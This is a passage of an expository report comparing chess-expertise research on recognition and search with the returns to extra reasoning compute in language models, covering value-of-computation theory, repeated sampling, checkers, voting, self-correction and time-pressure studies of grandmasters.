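# What Human Expertise Research Suggests about Returns to Deliberation in AI Reasoning

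## Recognition, search and thinking time

Research on expertise examines how skilled people make good decisions, including how much those decisions depend on recognizing at once what a situation calls for and how much on working through the possibilities. Much of this research uses chess, where the rules are fixed, players have numerical ratings, and researchers can check afterwards whether a move was good. The findings are relevant to artificial intelligence because developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let a trained model spend more or less computation on a problem.

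Studies of people can show what determines how much better an AI system's answer should be when it gets ten times as long on a problem, though they cannot give the number. The main factors are how good the first ideas tend to be and whether the thinker can tell a better idea from a worse one.

In this report, recognition means reaching a candidate answer or a judgement at once, from patterns learned through experience or training. A candidate is a proposed move, diagnosis or answer that has not yet been accepted. Search means generating possible steps or answers, following out their consequences and comparing them. Deliberation is all the thinking, by a person or a machine, that comes after the first recognised answer. The returns to deliberation are the improvement in performance that a given increase in thinking time or computation produces.

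### One chess position

Between 1938 and 1943 the Dutch psychologist and tournament player Adriaan de Groot showed chess players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), he calls the most used position "Position A". Nineteen players tried it, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

White is to move and has 56 legal moves, only one of which wins. The winning move is to capture a knight in the centre of the board with a bishop that is aimed down a long diagonal towards Black's king. Black can recapture in three ways. If the other knight takes, White wins a piece. If a bishop takes, White gains a rook for a bishop or knight, which is also enough to win. If a pawn takes, the material stays level, but Black's remaining knight can hardly move, and White brings up the queen with a much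 better position. A complete proof of the win is much deeper, but these three short lines were enough for the grandmasters to play the move.

Following the three recaptures takes only a little search. The player also needs recognition, first to think of the capture and then to see, without calculating further, that the last of the three positions is good for White. De Groot found that most of the weaker players had difficulty mainly because they did not seriously consider giving up a strong attacking bishop for a knight, not because of the depth of calculation. Many of them never mentioned the move.

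More time did not necessarily help players find the best move. The Dutch master Nico Cortlever spent 18 minutes on Position A and examined eleven different first moves, compared with an average of about five. The winning capture does not appear in the record of his thoughts, and he chose a rook move instead. The Estonian grandmaster Paul Keres chose the capture after six minutes, but he did not see its strength immediately. His first comment on it was "Nothing special. Let's calculate it though", and he changed his mind after calculating.

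### What separated the grandmasters from the experts

De Groot compared the records of five grandmasters with those of five experts, who were strong club players a level below master. He had expected the grandmasters to calculate deeper.

| Position A, averages | Five grandmasters | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Deepest line, in single moves by either side | 6.8 | 6.6 |
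| All moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Players who chose the winning capture | 4 | 0 |

The grandmasters considered hardly more moves than the experts and did not look much further ahead, but they chose far better moves and did so somewhat faster. De Groot thought they saw almost immediately what mattered in the position and so focused their calculation on the moves that deserved it. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet reports de Groot's view that Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

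Ten records from one position are limited evidence, and de Groot himself described weaknesses in the method. Thinking aloud slows a player down. Some thoughts pass too quickly to report and others never reach awareness, so a record is more reliable evidence of what a player considered than of what he didn't consider. The grandmasters also tried less hard than they would have in a tournament.

The main result has still held up fairly well. In *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave Position A to 48 Swiss players in four skill classes. The masters considered the fewest first moves, averaging 3.2 against 6.5 for players two classes below them. The number of positions players visited while calculating did not differ reliably between classes. The masters did look somewhat deeper on average than the weakest group, a difference that de Groot's small sample of strong players could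 not have shown. A later study, *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), also supported his overall conclusions.

The deepest line anyone in the Swiss sample calculated, 23 single moves, came from a player two classes below master. Gobet thinks this player could not judge the positions he was reaching, so he had to continue until he reached an ending simple enough to assess. A master with better judgement could have stopped much earlier. Long deliberation can therefore be a sign of weak recognition, so it is risky to infer the value of thinking time from how much of it experts use.

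De Groot's comparison also can't show how much a player gains from more thinking time, because he compared different players who thought for roughly similar lengths of time. Measuring the returns to deliberation requires comparing the same player, or the same system, with more and less time. Grandmasters and experts could search equally much and both gain a lot from an extra ten minutes, or both gain nothing. Only experiments that vary thinking time can settle this, and psychologists dispute how much worse chess experts play when they have less of it.

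### Chunks: what recognition might consist of

If masters do not search much more than weaker players, something else must explain their strength. De Groot found a clue when he showed players positions for two to fifteen seconds and asked them to reproduce them from memory. Euwe scored 93%, as did de Groot, who stood in for the masters. A local champion scored 68% and an ordinary club player 51%.

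Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test at Carnegie Mellon University with a master, a good club player and a beginner, and added a control in which the pieces were placed at random. After five seconds with a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master put around 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. On the random positions, the master's advantage disappeared and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real ones, so the master did not simply have a better memory.

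Chase and Simon concluded that the master sees groups of pieces where the beginner sees single ones. They called such a group a chunk. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items for anyone, but if each item stands for a familiar cluster of four or five pieces, a handful covers most of the board. The players placed pieces in quick bursts with pauses of two seconds or more between them, as one would expect if they were unpacking one chunk and then fetching the next.

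The theory needs to explain how remembering a position helps a player find a move in it. It proposes that chunks work like the "if" part of an if–then rule, so when the player sees the pattern, a plausible move comes to mind. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) defends an estimate that an expert needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of these patterns, which would help explain why mastery takes years.

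The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that most of the chunks were too small to pick out a good move, and that the theory did not allow for looking ahead. Gobet and Simon partly accepted the first point. After later experiments found much larger chunks in masters, Gobet and Simon revised the theory to include big, flexible patterns that also contain plans and evaluations. They rejected his second point. In chunking theory, a player who imagines a move pictures the new position, recognises patterns in it, and gets further moves from them, so recognition operates at every step of the search.

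The returns to deliberation depend on what recognition contributes. If it only supplied first guesses, more thinking time would just mean more search to correct them. If it also guides the search and helps the thinker evaluate the results, an extra minute benefits a thinker with good patterns more than one without them, until those patterns show that the problem is settled.

### From chess players to language models

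A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network computes how likely each possible next token is, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. When a model answers a question directly, the answer begins with the first token it generates. This is the closest a language model comes to recognition, because the reply comes straight from patterns stored in the network during training.

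A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its R1 model. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format, without grading the intermediate steps. Even so, the model learned to work through problems in stages, backtrack, and correct its own mistakes. Commercial models now have settings for reasoning effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, had roughly five or six for each model size.

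An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, for example to run code or look something up, and feeds the results back to it. An agent fixing a software bug can write a patch, run the tests, see them fail and try again. The tests act as a checker, meaning whatever is used to distinguish good candidates from bad ones. A chess player relies mostly on his own judgement as a checker, whereas a good test suite does not depend on the model's judgement at all. This is probably the largest single difference between the human and machine cases.

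Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses to do a task. A developer can cap it with a token budget, the largest number of tokens the model may process or write on one task. There are two basic ways to use the budget. A serial approach puts it all into one long attempt, in which later steps can build on earlier ones. A parallel approach divides it among several independent attempts, and a checker or vote must then choose between them.

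So a direct answer looks like recognition, and a reasoning trace or an agent's retries look like search. The mapping is useful but loose, in ways that affect how far the human evidence carries over:

- One pass through a network is not a human glance. It yields a single token, so a direct answer of 200 tokens already takes 200 passes, each of which builds on the text so far. Some looking ahead could also take place inside the network without leaving any trace in the text.
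- A reasoning trace is not a clean record of search. Much of it may restate the problem or repeat a check. De Groot's caution about spoken protocols seems to apply here too, and Raschka warns against assuming that "reasoning models" reason as people do.
- Tokens are not seconds. Ten parallel attempts cost ten times the computation but need take no longer by the clock, whereas a person cannot split into ten. Nor does a person who thinks for longer become a different person, while a comparison between a direct model and a reasoning model usually changes the training along with the budget.

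The human studies are therefore more useful for suggesting which conditions make extra thinking helpful than for predicting how many points a given number of tokens will add to a model's score.

### How to read a returns curve

The natural way to show returns is to plot performance against budget. The budget axis is usually logarithmic, so the step from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. This fits a huge range of budgets onto one page, but it also makes the gains seem to take fewer tokens than they do.

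Suppose a model scores 40% with 1,000 tokens per problem, 50% with 10,000 and 60% with 100,000. On a logarithmic axis these points lie on a straight line, which has the form

score = a + b × log₁₀(budget)

where b is the gain from each tenfold increase, here ten percentage points. The first ten points cost 9,000 extra tokens and the next ten cost 90,000. Each equal gain multiplies the cost by the same factor, and the benefit of one more token shrinks in proportion to the number already spent. Doubling the budget brings about three points wherever on the line one starts. The slope b is also the answer to the question about ten times as long, for as long as the line stays straight. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about a reasoning model's scores on hard mathematics problems, where a straight line on such a chart meant that steady gains required exponential growth in tokens.

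Such a line cannot stay straight forever when the score is a percentage, because the score cannot exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range of budgets, the curve looks like a stretched S, and it may flatten well before 100%. A plateau is a range of budgets over which further deliberation brings little or no gain. On the graph, the curve stays level there even though each step to the right is a several-fold increase in budget. A curve that levels off at 40% suggests that there are some problems the system will not solve by thinking longer in the same way.

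Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes how an improved system would appear on such a chart. If the whole curve moves to the left, the same results take less computation by a constant factor, which is a welcome but modest gain. A steeper slope or a higher plateau is worth more, because extra computation then brings gains it did not bring before. The essay also warns against comparing systems that use different amounts of computation. When OpenAI presented its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles in December 2024, o3's highest setting used over 1,000 times as much computation as the lowest setting of its predecessor, o1. The two models' ranges did not overlap on the chart, so readers could not tell how much of the jump came from a better model and how much from more computation.

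For games, researchers mostly measure performance in Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which only differences count. If one player's rating is D points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives about 0.64, or 64 points from 100 games, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. Unlike a percentage, the scale has no built-in ceiling, so when an Elo curve bends the cause lies in the players or the game.

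A common measure of AI agents' ability is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a stated probability, such as 50% or 80%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks that people have also completed while being timed. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work and does not measure how long the model spent thinking.

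## What theory predicts about the value of further thought

A returns curve shows how much extra thinking helped, but not why it helped or why the gains stopped. Fairly simple mathematics can explain much of both. Some of that mathematics comes from 1980s work on game programs, and some from researchers trying to account for the curves they measured on language models.

### The value of a minute's thought

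Thinking about a decision does not usually improve the options. It improves the choice among them, so it has value only if it might change that choice. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this idea to control how a game program searches. They worked with a quantity called the value of computation:

value of computation = expected value of the choice after thinking − value of the present best choice − cost of thinking

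Suppose a chess player's best move so far gives a 0.60 chance of winning. An alternative gives either 0.75 or 0.35, with equal probability, and a minute's thought would reveal which. The alternative averages 0.55, so without further thought the player would choose the first move. After thinking, the player switches if the alternative gives 0.75 and otherwise keeps the first move. This raises the average chance of winning to 0.675, so the minute of thought is worth 0.075, before subtracting the value of the time used.

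If the rival move could be worth at most 0.50, the minute of thought would be worth nothing. The player might learn just as much about the rival move, but would play the first move anyway.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives a general formula for the benefit of examining a rival:

expected benefit = ∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, for x from α upwards

Here α is the value of the current best move, and p(x) is the probability density of the rival move's value after further thought. Outcomes in which the rival's value stays below α add nothing to the value of thinking. Thinking is more valuable when the moves' values are uncertain and close together, but closeness alone is not enough. If the player already knows that two moves are about equally good, the choice between them hardly matters, and more time spent on it is mostly wasted.

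This leads to a stopping rule, which is to keep taking the step of thought with the highest net benefit and to act when no step has a positive net benefit. Russell tested the rule in a program for the board game Othello, playing it against a standard search program that judged positions the same way. When the standard program searched six moves deep, Russell's program won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, while the standard program examined 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to judge playing strength with much confidence, but the sixtyfold reduction in search is unlikely to be due to chance.

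*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that an ideal thinker takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the amount each step subtracts from the payoff. The value of perfect information is how much better the choice would be if the thinker knew exactly what every option was worth. In the chess example it is 0.075, so if each step subtracted 0.001, an ideal thinker would average at most 75 steps. A particular decision can still take far longer, because the evidence may repeatedly return to favoring neither option.

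Judging each step on its own can make a thinker stop too early. Suppose a player has a safe move worth 0.60 and is considering a sacrifice that the opponent can answer in two ways. The sacrifice is worth 0.80 if both answers fail and 0.30 otherwise, and each answer has an independent, even chance of failing. If the player checks one answer and finds that it fails, the sacrifice is worth 0.55, which is still less than the safe move. Neither check could change the move by itself, so a player who valued them one at a time would make neither. But a quarter of the time both answers fail, and the player would gain 0.20 by choosing the sacrifice, so making both checks is worth 0.05 on average.

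De Groot's Position A has this structure, since all three recaptures have to be acceptable to White. Russell and Wefald recognised that looking only one step ahead is wrong in general, and Hay and colleagues showed that a thinker who follows this rule can stop too early but will never continue when an ideal thinker would stop. A short flat stretch on a returns curve is therefore weak evidence that further thought is useless.

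### Repeated attempts and the checker

A language model can make many attempts at a problem that are independent of each other, which makes the mathematics easy. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and a perfect checker picks out a right answer whenever there is one. The model then fails only if every attempt fails, so

chance of success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, that chance is 65% for ten attempts, 88% for twenty and more than 99% for fifty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested the formula on 128 competition mathematics problems with a family of small language models. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the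 formula predicts.

If p is zero on half the problems, the curve levels off at 50%, however good the checker is. Nico Cortlever's long search of Position A, which seems never to have included the winning move, looks like a human example of this. In practice, a p of zero is hard to distinguish from a very small one. A problem with p = 0.0001 will probably remain unsolved after hundreds of attempts, but about 7,000 attempts give an even chance of solving it.

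Most checkers are imperfect. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and also 5% of incorrect ones. If a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, about 69% of the programs that pass are correct. If it writes one only 1% of the time, that share falls to about 17%. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't raise the share of passing programs that are correct. The same checker is therefore much less useful to a weak model than to a strong one.

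Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They collected many solutions to short programming tasks, kept the ones that passed the standard tests, and ran those through a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models had more solutions that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. The problems still unsolved after ten attempts tend to be hard, and a solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong even if it passes the standard tests.

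Without any checker, a common substitute is a majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer. Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency to give one answer more often than others. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and many other answers the remaining 30%. A single attempt is right 30% of the time. A vote over 25 attempts returns the right answer about 27% of the time, a vote over 100 does so about 11% of the time, and with enough attempts the vote almost never does. If the 30% and 40% were swapped, voting would improve accuracy just as reliably.

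Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out what happens when a test contains both kinds of question. Take a test of two-option questions, where the model is right 70% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the other half. The same attempts give very different curves depending on how the system chooses among them:

| Attempts per question | Score with a majority vote | Score with a perfect checker |
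|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 9 | 58% | over 99% |
| 25 | 57% | nearly 100% |
| 101 | 51% | nearly 100% |

The voting score first rises because the easier questions improve quickly, then falls towards 50% as the vote gets the harder ones wrong more consistently. Chen and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. The perfect-checker column shows that correct answers were among the candidates even when the vote went wrong, although the comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since anyone with a perfect checker could simply try both options on a two-option question.

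### Revising an answer

Independent attempts are a poor model of someone who looks over an answer and changes it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe that process with two rates. One is the chance that the model keeps a right answer when it reconsiders, and the other is the chance that it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. If A is accuracy before a round of revision, then

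accuracy after the round = keep × A + fix × (1 − A)

After many rounds, accuracy approaches

ceiling = fix / (1 − keep + fix)

Suppose that in each round of revision a model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy will move towards 0.15 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 75%, wherever it starts. A model that starts at 60% rises to 63% after one round, while one that starts at 85% falls to 83%. The second model spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones, even though it spoils only one right answer in twenty. A thinker whose first answers are better therefore has to be more careful about changing them.

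Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight sets of questions, asking each question again for five rounds. They estimated the rates from a single round, and the predicted curves fitted the later rounds well. The models had no outside help, but a perfect checker would raise the keep rate to 100%, which would lift the ceiling to 100% for any model that sometimes corrects a wrong answer.

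Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, offer a different explanation of why longer thinking might first help and then harm. They treat possible answers as points on a line and assume that longer thinking spreads a model's answers more widely. If the answers start out clustered away from the correct one, some spreading makes correct answers more common, but too much makes them rare again. If the cluster is already centred on the correct answer, any spreading lowers accuracy. The assumption is a strong one, because longer thinking might instead move the whole cluster towards the correct answer, which would avoid this decline. Still, the explanation shows that accuracy can rise because guesses are more varied, rather than because the reasoning is better.

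### How recognition and search combine

Recognition can make search far more productive. Suppose a chess player considers b candidate moves at every step and follows all of them to the same depth. The number of positions at the end is b multiplied by itself once for each step, so a budget of N positions reaches

depth = log N / log b

A player who searches 10,000 positions and considers ten moves at each step reaches a depth of 4. If recognition narrows the choice to three moves, the same search reaches a depth of about 8.4. Reaching that depth with ten moves per step would take some 240 million positions, so the better recognition is equivalent to searching 24,000 times as many positions. A player who considered 56 moves at each step, the number that are legal in Position A, would reach a depth of little more than 2.

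Better recognition also makes the returns curve steeper. Each tenfold increase in budget adds one step of depth when b = 10 and about two when b = 3. Recognition and search are then what economists call complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

The formula leaves out the risk of discarding the right move. If the three candidates include it 95% of the time at each step, the chance of keeping the right line for eight steps is about 66%. The formula also treats depth as the goal, but searching deeper helps only if the player can judge the positions at the end. De Groot's grandmasters chose far better moves than the experts while searching to nearly the same depth.

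Recognition can also replace search, because more thinking cannot improve a first answer that is already right. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) use the formula for repeated attempts to show how recognition and search go from making each other more valuable to replacing each other. Suppose training raises the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 11%. With a single attempt, the model gains one percentage point. With ten attempts, it gains nearly four, as its success rate rises from 65% to 69%. With a hundred attempts, it gains practically nothing, because it already succeeded almost every time. If the chance per attempt is already at least 50%, extra attempts never make better training more valuable.

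Skill and thinking time tend to be complements when problems are hard for the thinker and the budget is small, and substitutes once the thinker can solve most problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern for language models, in which extra computation helps a model little if it is too weak for the task, a lot if its ability is middling, and little if it already gets most of the answers right.

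One set of results partly bears this out. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), models received 15 to 20 times the computation of an ordinary reasoned answer:

| Tasks | Starting accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Medium | 53.0% | 8.5 | 18% |
| Hard | 8.4% | 9.0 | 10% |

The easy tasks gained the fewest points, as one would expect, because most first answers were already right and the tasks had only 5.6 points left to gain. But thinking removed the largest share of errors on these tasks. Anyone claiming that thinking helps most on hard problems should therefore specify the measure. The results also show no sign of the weakest regime, since the hard tasks gained as many points as the medium ones.

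*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives an optimal length of reasoning for a given problem and predicts that this length falls as models become more capable. One reason to expect this is amortisation, in which training lets a system immediately produce answers that it previously had to search for.

### Why average curves look smooth

Under the formula for repeated attempts, success on any single problem goes from unlikely to almost certain within about a hundredfold increase in budget. Yet average scores on a whole test often rise over a much wider range, in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget. The mix of problems on the test seems to explain the difference.

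Imagine a test of five problems, with chances of success per attempt of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and a perfect checker:

| Attempts | Success on the middle problem | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 93% |

Through most of the table, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 points to the average because it makes roughly one more problem solvable. The average therefore follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with a slope b close to 20. None of the five individual problems follows that line, because nearly all the benefit of extra attempts on each one falls within a narrow range of budgets.

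The line is straight because the difficulties are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Other mixes of difficulty give other shapes. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues find that a broad spread of difficulty gives a smooth curve and that clusters of similar problems give steps. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if enough of the problems are extremely hard, the average follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failures by about the same factor. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times as many attempts roughly halve the failures. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, but the average falls much more slowly because, after many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures are on the hardest problems.

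Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also built a more detailed model, in which a task requires several skills in the right order. It reproduced the nearly straight curves published for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on a mathematics competition. They chose plausible settings for the model and did not measure them independently, so the match shows only that this kind of explanation could account for the curves.

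A smooth curve on a benchmark therefore depends on the problems chosen as well as on the system. If the test-makers replaced the easiest fifth of the problems with very hard ones, the slope could change even if the model stayed the same. Even when the average gain is steady, a user with one particular problem is more likely to see no progress for a long time and then a solution, or no solution at all, than steady progress.

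### Conditions for positive returns

These models use different mathematics, but between them they give four conditions for further thought to improve answers. Researchers can test each one separately:

- **The thinker can generate the right candidate.** For a language model, the test is to draw many answers and see whether any is right. For a chess player, it is whether the winning move ever appears in a record of thinking aloud, though such records are incomplete.
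- **The checker can identify it.** The test is to compare how often any candidate is right with how often the final choice is. A large gap means that a better checker would help more than additional candidates.
- **The first answer is not already right.** Accuracy at the smallest budget shows how much room there is for improvement.
- **Errors do not accumulate faster than the thinker corrects them.** The test is to count changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right as thinking continues. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that stopping a model at its first right answer would beat letting it think on, and *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that extra tokens eventually lowered scores on competition mathematics.

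Extra thinking will not help on a problem if any of these conditions fails completely. If they all hold, it should help by an amount that depends on quantities such as p, the checker's error rate, and the rates of keeping and fixing answers. These quantities differ from one kind of task to another.

### Thinkers that learn as they go

The most serious objection to these mathematical models is that they assume a thinker that does not change as it works. The formula for repeated attempts uses the same p on the tenth try as on the first, and the formula for self-correction assumes the model revises its fifth answer exactly as it revised its first. But a mathematician who fails with one method learns something about the problem and tries another, and a reasoning model may do the same within one long answer. The mathematical models could then predict a plateau where a real thinker would find a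 new approach.

The returns to further thought measured on one model may also be a poor guide to the returns for later models, because training can change them. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simplified system in which training reduces the number of very hard problems, which changes the returns to repeated attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats the budgets for training and for repeated attempts as a single choice, because the best use of each depends on the other.

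Resource rationality is the view that a good thinker makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity and does not always look for the perfect answer. On this view, part of the problem is deciding what to think about next. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats this as a series of choices between further computations and stopping. Each computation uses some of the thinker's limited resources and changes what the thinker believes, and a program can learn which choices tend to be worthwhile. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to language models.

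The value of computation depends on what the thinker expects from the next step, given everything learned so far, so p need not stay fixed. Suppose the thinker faces a problem from the earlier test, where half the problems are impossible and the rest have p = 0.1, and cannot tell which kind it is. The first attempt has a 5% chance of success. The chance for the next attempt falls to 2.6% after ten failures and 1.1% after twenty, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is impossible. If a solution is worth 100 times as much as the time an attempt takes, the thinker should give up after 21 failures. A failure that suggested a better method would instead raise the chance of success and make it worth continuing.

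This reply meets the objection in principle but leaves two problems in practice. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that choosing the best possible sequence of computations is intractable, although some thought about what to think about can still be better than none. Almost any amount of thinking is also ideal for some assumed value of time, so a researcher who chooses that value after seeing the results can explain nearly anything.

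A thinker who stops at a sensible point has already taken the most valuable steps and skipped those that were not worth the time. Theory therefore predicts that losing a minute will usually hurt such a thinker's results more than an extra minute would improve them, which experiments can test.

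## Chess experts given less time or more

Chess has several formats that differ mainly in how long players can think. A grandmaster has about three minutes per move on average in a classical tournament game and less than 30 seconds in a rapid game. In blitz, each player gets five minutes for the whole game, or about 7.5 seconds per move. The same people play all three formats, so researchers can compare how well they play with more or less time.

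Psychologists have mostly used comparisons of fast and slow play to ask whether strong players depend more on recognition or on search. A player in a hurry can still recognise familiar patterns but has less time to calculate. Some therefore argue that if fast play is nearly as good as slow play, strong players must rely mainly on recognition. Researchers on both sides largely accept each other's measurements, but they disagree about whether the loss in quality is small and what a small loss would mean.

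### Kasparov against several opponents at once

In a series of matches against national teams, the world champion Garry Kasparov played between four and eight opponents simultaneously. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, estimated from the results that he played only slightly below his tournament rating, although he faced about half a dozen grandmasters and had much less time for each move. They concluded that chess at this level depends much more on recognition than on looking ahead.

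Kasparov's drop was about 100 rating points. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubted that this was slight, since it would have taken him from first in the world to around tenth, or to around sixtieth in the 2007 rankings. The drop was large compared with the gaps between elite players, but small compared with the full range of chess skill. In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (2024), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan puts a bright beginner at about 1000 and a player of world championship class at about 2800.

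The estimate is also imprecise. After adding four more matches, Gobet reported a median result of 2682 for Kasparov, with the middle half of the results spanning about 200 points. Chance could produce much of this scatter because the matches were short. If a player scores 4½ points from six games, half a point more or less changes the implied rating by 70 to 90 points.

Tournament players plan their next moves while the opponent is thinking, but Kasparov spent that time at other boards. He therefore lost more thinking time than his own clock would show, which makes his results more impressive. However, his opponents were weaker than he was. A much stronger player can often win by playing sound, natural moves and waiting for a mistake, whereas an equal opponent would force him to calculate. The same shortage of time might have hurt his results more against players of his own strength.

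### What blitz rankings can show

Kasparov is one player, and an exceptional one. *Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess* (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) compared the moves that masters and class B players, who are ordinary club players, made in normal and speed games. Two grandmasters rated the moves, and the loss from playing fast seemed small. But their ratings did not distinguish the masters from the club players even in normal games, so they could easily have failed to detect the effect of a few minutes' thought. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst raised the objection about the ratings, which Gobet reports in his reply to them.

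Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, analyzed three samples of blitz tournaments, in which players get less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, which is a correlation of 0.9. Someone who saw only the blitz results could therefore rank the players by their strength at normal time limits fairly accurately, though with some sizeable errors. If the ratings in a tournament had a standard deviation of 200 points, predictions from blitz would typically be wrong by nearly 90 points.

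This correlation does not measure how much any one player gains from more time. Suppose three players rated 2000, 2200 and 2400 choose moves in blitz as good as those that players rated 1900, 2000 and 2100 choose with full time. Their blitz performance predicts their ratings perfectly, but they lose 100, 200 and 300 points by playing fast. If each of them lost 500 points instead, the correlation would be just as high. Blitz results would not reveal such a shared loss, because the opponents are equally short of time.

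In the example, the gaps between the players also halve while their order stays the same. Van Harreveld and colleagues looked for this kind of change among players of various strengths on an online chess server, and then in world championship matches. In both, differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits tightened. If strong players relied more on recognition than weak ones, having less time should have hurt the weak players more and made skill differences more important. The researchers concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

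Burns had also expected players to perform more equally with less time. He found that they did, though the effect was weaker among stronger players. The two sets of results are therefore easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them.

The gaps may also shrink because players at every level sometimes overlook a threat or run out of time when they have only seconds per move. Such accidents make results more random, so skill would predict results less well even if search contributed nothing to the strong players' advantage.

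### Counting grandmasters' blunders

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by judging the moves rather than the results. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, took games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where top grandmasters played rapid games both normally and blindfold, without seeing the board. They compared these with classical games between the same players. They used a strong chess program to identify blunders, generally defined as moves 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

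| Format | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid, blindfold | About the same as rapid | 7.63 |

The players blundered reliably less often in classical games than in either kind of fast game, rapid or blindfold. The difference between the two fast kinds could have been due to chance. Chabris and Hearst found the same pattern when they counted only larger errors, of at least three, six or nine pawns.

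Gobet disputed the claim that the harm from faster play was "definite and substantial". He replied that cutting thinking time more than sixfold had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5%, an increase of fewer than two per 1,000 moves. If search were the key to chess skill, he argued, so large a cut should have done more damage. He also thought the statistical test was unsuitable because it treated moves as independent, when one blunder may make another more likely and a few players might have made most of the blunders. He added that nobody could say whether the increase was large without theoretical predictions or figures for weaker players.

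At these rates, a grandmaster would blunder about once in five 40-move games at classical time controls and slightly more than once in four at rapid, a difference of one blunder every 14 games or so. This could matter in a long match between equals, but it would hardly bring a grandmaster down to an amateur's level.

Gobet also criticized the measure because programs used in this way mostly catch gross tactical mistakes, while top players probably lose more games through small errors that add up. If he is right, a count of blunders leaves out much of what the players lost by playing fast, which weakens his own case.

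### Rating points per doubling of time

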